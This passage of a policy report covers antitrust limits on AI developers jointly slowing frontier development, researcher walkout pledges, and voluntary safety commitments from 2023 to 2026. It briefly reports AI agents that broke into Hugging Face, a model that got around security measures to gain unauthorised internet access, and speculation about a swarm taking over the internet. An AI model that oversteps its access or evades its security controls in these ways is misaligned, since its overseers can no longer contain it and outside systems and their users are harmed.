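2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
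3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme stops work only after a test finds a danger. It can still be very demanding, because if D's model fails, A has to stop work on its own similar models even though A has done nothing wrong. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to fail and how similar another model must be for work on it to stop too.

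They described four versions. The table puts them in order of antitrust risk, as Felstead judged it in 2025 and 2026.

| Version | What developers commit to | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Nothing beyond obeying the law | A regulator | None |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, but they face public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises one shared auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | The auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
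| Pausing agreement | They promise each other to pause | Each other | High, with a risk of per se illegality |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would help and what developers might accept. They imagined that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but said they were not antitrust experts. Felstead was less confident, because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason.

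Only the legal requirement would bind a developer that refuses to take part. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that one such developer might be enough to cause severe harm, but they advised participants not to retaliate against it, for antitrust reasons. The participants would have to rely on public pressure.

The scheme also raises antitrust concerns. Alaga and Schuett warned that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and suggested transparent tests and whistleblower protection as safeguards. They also expected investors to tolerate a pause, because investors would have few good alternatives if the leading developers all took part. An antitrust plaintiff could argue that customers would have few good alternatives too.

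### The dispute over a waiver

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations between competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

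They may both have been right, because they seem to have meant different things. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, described the talks as cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understood Amodei's waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

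Companies can already exchange technical warnings fairly freely. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* called that statement a useful model, but noted that it doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace or the timing of releases.

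*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. The act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output from these protections. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a new exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Bloomberg reported that Congress was considering it as part of the annual defence bill. The exemption would not by itself allow developers to agree on a slower pace of development.

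Officials from both parties were sceptical of anything wider. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the division in 2026, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

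Gomez's objection is strongest against a waiver that lets the participants decide whom their limits favour. It is weaker against a waiver that covers only warnings about dangerous models and lets any developer take part, but companies can probably already do most of what such a narrow waiver would allow.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argued that the essay and the other companies' public support for it amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

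The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not merely that they praised the same idea. The case is still at an early stage. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the others, which is a procedural ruling. But the suit shows how little it takes to bring a claim, since four customers filed it within a week, without waiting for any federal agency.

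Clearer guidance from the agencies would help, but they have been slow to provide it. They withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and opened an inquiry into replacing them on 23 February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University asked for more certainty about joint safety testing. The comment period closed in May, and *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter analysis from the summer, found that the agencies had not issued new guidelines. Mondaq reported that by the autumn the Justice Department was said to be considering updated guidance.

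Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. ProMarket noted that the department quickly approved several joint efforts to supply medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favourable letter makes a federal case less likely but doesn't rule one out or stop states or customers from suing. Only a law requiring the pause would protect developers completely, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

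### What employees may refuse to do

Employees can lawfully do together much of what their employers can't. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not an article of commerce, and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 limits the power of federal courts to forbid strikes. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court read these laws together and exempted unions from antitrust law as long as they act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. The Washington lawyers could not use this exemption because they were independent businesses. B's executives could not safely organise a walkout at A either.

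The exemption doesn't stop an employer from firing people who refuse to work. For protection against being fired, employees depend on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers them when they act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1959, seven non-union machine-shop workers in Baltimore walked out because the shop was bitterly cold, and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers in 1962.

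The National Labor Relations Act clearly protects employees who walk out over pay, hours or safety at work, but it may not protect AI researchers who walk out to slow the race because of its danger to the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board held that two nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline were not protected, because they had acted for the patients and not for themselves. Researchers would have a better claim if they demanded a change to their own working conditions, such as the right to refuse dangerous projects without punishment.

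Employees' legal protection also depends on how they refuse. Those who strike lawfully remain protected by the National Labor Relations Act, although their employer may hire permanent replacements. Those who stay at work on full pay but refuse some of their tasks usually lose that protection. The act does not protect supervisors or managers. A senior researcher who uses real discretion in assigning work to a team may count as a supervisor, so the people best able to slow a project often have the least legal protection against being fired.

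A's employees can pressure A even if its management has no interest in the norm. B's employees have less freedom to help. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the American dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the limits on court orders against strikes still applied even though the union's motive was political. In a separate case that year, it held that the boycott was illegal because it hurt companies that were not party to the dispute. The same rule would apply to a union at B if it called a strike to make B stop doing business with A.

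Employees can resign, however, and those ready to leave for good need less legal protection. The most successful staff threat in the industry relied on this freedom. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

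The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so leaving would have hurt OpenAI far more than it hurt them. They also worked for one company, and nearly all of them signed. But they were not asking for restraint, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Employees can resist a slowdown as effectively as they can push for one.

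Employees have restrained a large developer before. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The employees won these concessions from an unwilling management, but Google removed the promise on weapons in 2025, less than seven years after making it.

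### From a statement to a pledge

The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. They wanted the government's help in preparing for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Wildeford told Fortune that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

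The signers did not say what they would do if the government refused, so their statement was a request rather than a threat. It may still have reassured employees who thought colleagues at rival companies didn't share their concerns. It also helped the subscribers who sued in September, which the signers probably didn't intend. The subscribers cited it as early evidence of an illegal agreement, although most signers could not commit their companies to anything.

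*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, proposed that researchers promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier laboratory made the same promise. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Both numbers would be set after a survey of what researchers would accept. A website would confirm where each person worked, keep names secret until the condition was met, and publish the number of pledges at each laboratory without naming the laboratory.

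Like a minimum participation clause, the pledge spares people from acting alone, but it also lets the staff of any one laboratory block a walkout by not signing. The proposal lists seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Suppose *N*, the number of signatures required at each laboratory, is 100. If 500 people sign at each of six laboratories and 99 at the seventh, nobody has to stop work, despite 3,099 pledges. The seventh could well be Chinese, since researchers there may face consequences more serious than losing a job. A lower threshold for some laboratories would make a walkout more likely, but some laboratories could then carry on while their rivals stopped work.

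Many researchers in the United States depend on work visas and would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were fired. The website would have to verify their jobs without alerting their employers, and the proposal identifies no risk-free way to do that. The proposal also does not cover labour law, under which the mildest form of the pledge, refusing all work except safety work, may be one of the least protected.

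The proposal argued that the pledge would be useful even if nobody ever walked out. Many signatures would show how worried researchers were, and few signatures would show that the industry can't regulate itself. The second claim is doubtful, because researchers who didn't sign might have feared for their jobs or thought the risk was small, and companies would surely prefer the latter explanation.

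### When AI does the research

All this assumes that developers need their researchers. Nolan noted that, according to Anthropic, its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase by June 2026. The pledge's author thought laboratories still needed their people, but agreed that researchers' chance to have a major effect might be passing.

Suppose 30 percent of a laboratory's researchers walk out and nobody can cover for them. If people do all the research, progress falls by 30 percent. If AI systems do half of it without human help, progress falls by 15 percent, and if they do nine-tenths, by 3 percent. Researchers who want to use this leverage therefore have a reason to organise before AI systems do more of the research.

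The loss could be much larger if people still have to choose the experiments or check the results. A few dozen reviewers might then be able to delay the whole laboratory's work. A group that small is easier to organise than a thousand researchers, but it is also easier to replace or pay off. Worse, if the reviewers left, management could let the AI systems carry on without review. Reviewers who care about safety would then have removed the check they most wanted to keep. If management expects them to realise this, it has little reason to believe they will leave.

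## AI developers' agreements with and without the largest firms

Despite the legal risks, AI developers have made a series of public promises about safety since 2023. Usually several companies make the same promise to a government, or one company announces a measure and a rival says it will do the same. Few of these promises are contracts between competitors. Some of the arrangements include every large American developer, while others lack Google, Meta or SpaceXAI.

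Agreements among AI developers provide some evidence on whether a group can influence an outsider. For each agreement, it matters who joined, what the members gave up, what the outsiders lost, and whether any outsider changed its conduct because of the agreement. The last is the hardest to establish, because developers read the same news, face the same politicians and have similar accidents, so they may do similar things in the same month without influencing each other.

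### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI was not among the 16 signatories.

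In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, which at the time publicly released the weights of its main models.

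A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't require any disclosure. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, so the public had little other evidence of whether they kept their promises.

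The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for instance, had outside experts test GPT-4 before it signed. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a developer behind the leaders could sign without having any obligations until it overtook them. The version for the companies that joined in September covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

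The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had wider membership. All five large American developers signed, as did the Chinese company now called Z.ai. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own level, so it could keep the promise without giving up anything it had planned to do.

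Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which suggests that the commitments influenced the companies that made them. An effect on other companies is much harder to find. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, lost nothing by staying out, and there is no evidence that the commitments changed what it did.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the requirements of the AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Business Standard's summary, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, try to make the models misbehave in tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

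OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected strongly to the copyright chapter.

Meta still has to obey the Act in Europe. By refusing to sign, it lost a straightforward way to show that it complies, so it has to persuade regulators by other means. That penalty is small, but it may be enough when the law already requires most of the same conduct. In the five-developer example, A gains 4 by refusing a norm that imposes a burden of 14. If the law already requires three-quarters of what the norm does, A can refuse only the remaining quarter and gains only 1. A would then sign if signatories received any advantage worth more than 1 to it.

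Signing evidently did not offer Meta enough of an advantage, and there is no sign that the other companies' signatures influenced its decision. xAI's partial signature is more encouraging, because the separate chapters allowed xAI to accept the safety rules while rejecting the copyright rules. A group that mainly wants a reluctant developer to accept a safety norm may therefore do better to put its other demands in a separate document.

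### The replies to Amodei's September essay

The agreements of autumn 2026 began with Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed it an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was right but the details needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

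The essay probably prompted these replies, since they came so quickly. But a company can endorse a slower pace without slowing down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from public release. Holding back releases would do little about accidents that happen before release, and one such accident was a main reason for the essay.

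In July, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. His other reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which was greatly speeding up progress.

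News like this can make several developers more careful at once without any of them pressuring the others. In the example, suppose an accident raises the value that every developer places on restraint. At a cost of 14, A follows the norm without pressure once each point of restraint is worth more than 0.35 to it. The threshold is 0.7 for B and 1.4 for E. The largest developer should therefore be the first to respond to shared alarm, because its restraint reduces the risk more than any other developer's does.

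This explanation fits OpenAI's conduct better than pressure from Anthropic does. Altman said pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks. In an interview the day before the essay appeared, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its models had got around security measures and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard.

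Political pressure is another explanation. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections. Members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. That evening, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were just after regulatory capture. Each company therefore had a reason to act regardless of what the other did.

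### Evaluators inside the companies

The best evidence that one developer influenced another concerns a single measure in the essay. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He replied within two and a half hours and named the source of the idea. Amodei had called on governments to make other companies match his commitment, but OpenAI did so before any government had acted.

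This is a case of leading by example, without a threat. The rival was already worried, and the measure didn't require it to slow down. Both companies mainly give up secrecy, and the direct expense is small for companies of this size. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of October.

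The companies have also delivered less than they promised. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had warned in September that the companies would keep control of outside audits until they settled and published the details of their commitments.

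Still, the evaluators have given the public information it would not otherwise have. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

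Hassabis and Musk both praised the essay that day, but neither made a specific promise. A developer that doesn't admit evaluators loses little unless recruits, customers or regulators hold that against it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises led Google, Meta or SpaceXAI to admit evaluators in the same way.

### A standards body without a legal mandate

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint organisation to set safety standards. The idea came from Hassabis, who had called in July for a US body to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI had confirmed the work. Amodei's essay, published four days before that report, may have added urgency to the plan.

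Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then went ahead on their own and hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

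The companies modeled the new body's tasks on those of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Expulsion can put a firm out of business. No such law applies to the new body, so an AI developer that refused to join or was expelled could carry on as before.

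Until large customers insist on a certificate from the new body, Meta and SpaceXAI lose nothing by staying out. Both have less computing power than any of the three planners, so the planners' group already contains the largest developers and might need to bring in smaller ones, which is the opposite of the problem in B, C, D and E.

Smaller companies have reason to be suspicious of a testing body funded mostly by industry, as Hassabis wanted. It could depend financially on three of the companies it tests, and its standards would also affect their competitors. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Publishing decisions about membership, funding and appeals would partly address his accusation, but the companies had published none by late September.

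### The White House accord

On 29 September, the White House obtained a voluntary agreement that included all five large American developers, which the developers had not managed by themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of SpaceXAI) signed it, as did Nvidia.

Two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called predictions of an AI catastrophe irresponsible and "not grounded on science". The accord put no limit on the pace of development, so Nvidia could sign it without expecting to sell fewer chips. Nvidia also needs the government's permission to export its best chips, so it had a good reason to accept an invitation from the president. Its signature therefore doesn't show that Amodei or Altman had changed Huang's mind.

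President Trump was an unlikely ally for developers that wanted to slow down, since he had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". But he could bring in companies that a voluntary group of developers might not have reached, so the accord's wide membership is better evidence of the government's influence than of the developers' influence on each other.

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates, which Reuters reported from a White House statement:

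| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't access other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

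Unlike most of the promises from 2023, these have deadlines, so people will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews its compliance. None of the deadlines had passed when the companies met, so no one could yet check even whether they had hired auditors on time.

### The Paris call

In November, ten AI companies and six countries backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit, the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral, and the countries were Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

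The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut down systems that go wrong. A shutdown could be very expensive, depending on who decides that a system has gone wrong. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Of the autumn's events, Google's absence comes closest to the situation this report began with, because Google owns more AI chips than any other developer. But its absence doesn't show that it rejects the norm, since it had signed the White House accord and was planning a standards body with two of the companies that signed in Paris. It may have disliked the forum, the countries involved or some of the wording. Unless a group knows why a developer stayed out, it can't tell whether to offer a concession or apply pressure.

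Cohere signed the Paris call two months after Gomez accused two of the other signatories of forming a cartel. He said at the time that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute was over who writes them. His company's signature is consistent with that position, because governments and smaller developers took part in the call, while the three largest laboratories had been planning the standards body among themselves.

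Google and Meta lost no known benefit by not signing the call. The signatories could in theory pressure non-signatories by withholding early warnings from them, but this would be dangerous. A signatory that found a system spreading across the internet would want every developer to know, including those that had refused to sign. The call remained open to new signatures, and there is no evidence that it has changed what Google or Meta does.

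### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic took a more expensive step by itself on 30 November. In a second essay, Amodei announced that the company would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks so that Anthropic could improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and longer if that work was not finished. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

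He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay could use up half of that lead. The company kept selling its existing models during the delay, so any loss would come later.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, eleven days after they began trading. Tech Trenches gave two reasons to doubt that the rise shows investors reward caution. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also already told investors, in a filing on 26 October, that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. Tech Trenches also objected that outsiders can't check when pretraining would have started or when it does start.

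The October filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before announcing it, so the delay was not a response to anything OpenAI did at the end of November. OpenAI's pause in September could have encouraged it, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own wish to meet a higher standard.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei described the wait as an experiment in slowing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

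How much research time Anthropic would probably lose depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which it can keep using. Suppose researchers work 20 percent faster with the new model. During a 14-day wait, they do work with the old model that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 7 days. The rule therefore has more effect when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when its advocates think a slowdown matters most.

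Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers, though only for models much more capable than earlier ones, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. At a 20 percent gain in speed, developers would lose 10 to 15 days of research. The comparison is rough because the two rules apply to different models, but it suggests that Anthropic will accept much more delay if its competitors must accept it too.

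### Amodei's case for a law

In the September essay, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace AI, because it also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. In the second essay, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He did not say there that voluntary steps are useless, and Anthropic took several.

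Amodei based his proposal on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. A developer whose model reached a certain capability level could not go on to train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

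A law of this kind would bind a developer in A's position, but not developers in China. Amodei accepted that this limits how far democracies can slow down, because he doesn't want the delay to exceed their lead.

A law that applies to every developer can also fail to make them all careful. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with that law and kept a separate policy for its own use. He worried that xAI or Meta could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking them seriously, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could too. A legal duty to stop training at a defined point would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but legislators would have to find a measurement to define that point.

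### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI proposed such a measurement a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Society could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first one, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

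They suggested defining the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and lower numbers are better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI published its progress on this measure even though the figures could help competitors.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for an agreement. Diario TI reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable in other ways. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

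OpenAI wanted laboratories to agree on standards, while Anthropic wanted a law, so neither proposal counts as matching the other. OpenAI announced no new delay that day. Pachocki had already presented its idea on 22 November, so it was not a response to Amodei's second essay. The shared date may have more to do with ChatGPT's anniversary, which is also on 30 November.

If the developers are in a stag hunt, a shared measure would help by showing each whether the others are holding back, though it would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma. The proposal doesn't specify who would check the figures or what would happen to a developer that passed a threshold without safeguards. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability, so the companies may be able to agree on what to measure before they agree on who should set the limit.

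### How much of the industry each step covers

The computing power of the five large American developers gives a rough idea of how much of the industry took part in each step. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, and its figure for Google is Google DeepMind's share.

| Step | Participants among the five | Share of the five's compute | Slows development directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
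| White House accord | All five | 100% | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | All except Meta | 84% | No |
| Planned standards body | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 74% | Not so far |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI, Anthropic | 48% | No |
| Paris call | At least OpenAI and Anthropic | At least 48% | Only if a system goes wrong |
| September pause | OpenAI | 28% | Yes |
| Delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | 19% | Yes |

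Only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly slowed their own development, and each acted alone. The agreements with more members committed them to less, as Barrett's models of treaties predict. Amodei similarly thought that a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI would be the easiest agreement to reach between governments, and a general pause the hardest.

Seven steps are too few to prove a rule, and other explanations are possible. Developers may still be negotiating limits that take longer to settle than a promise to hire an auditor. A joint slowdown also carries more legal risk than joint testing, so the absence of a slowdown doesn't prove that developers would refuse one.

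### After 30 November

There is no public sign that Google, Meta or SpaceXAI responded to Anthropic's delay with a delay of its own, or that Nvidia changed its position. All four took part in the White House meeting three days later, but the meeting was about the accord they had signed in September.

Three days is too short to judge whether other developers will follow Anthropic. A developer that wanted to would have to rearrange training runs and explain the change to its investors. It might also say nothing in public; Anthropic first disclosed its own delay in a list of risks for investors. If the embedded evaluators were allowed to confirm the dates of training runs, each company could learn whether its rivals had slowed down.

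Even if Google postponed a training run after Anthropic did, Anthropic's example might not have been the reason. Google might have been responding to an accident of its own or a request from the White House. Evidence of influence would be stronger if Google had already scheduled the run, had suffered no accident, and postponed it for a similar length of time while citing Anthropic's decision.
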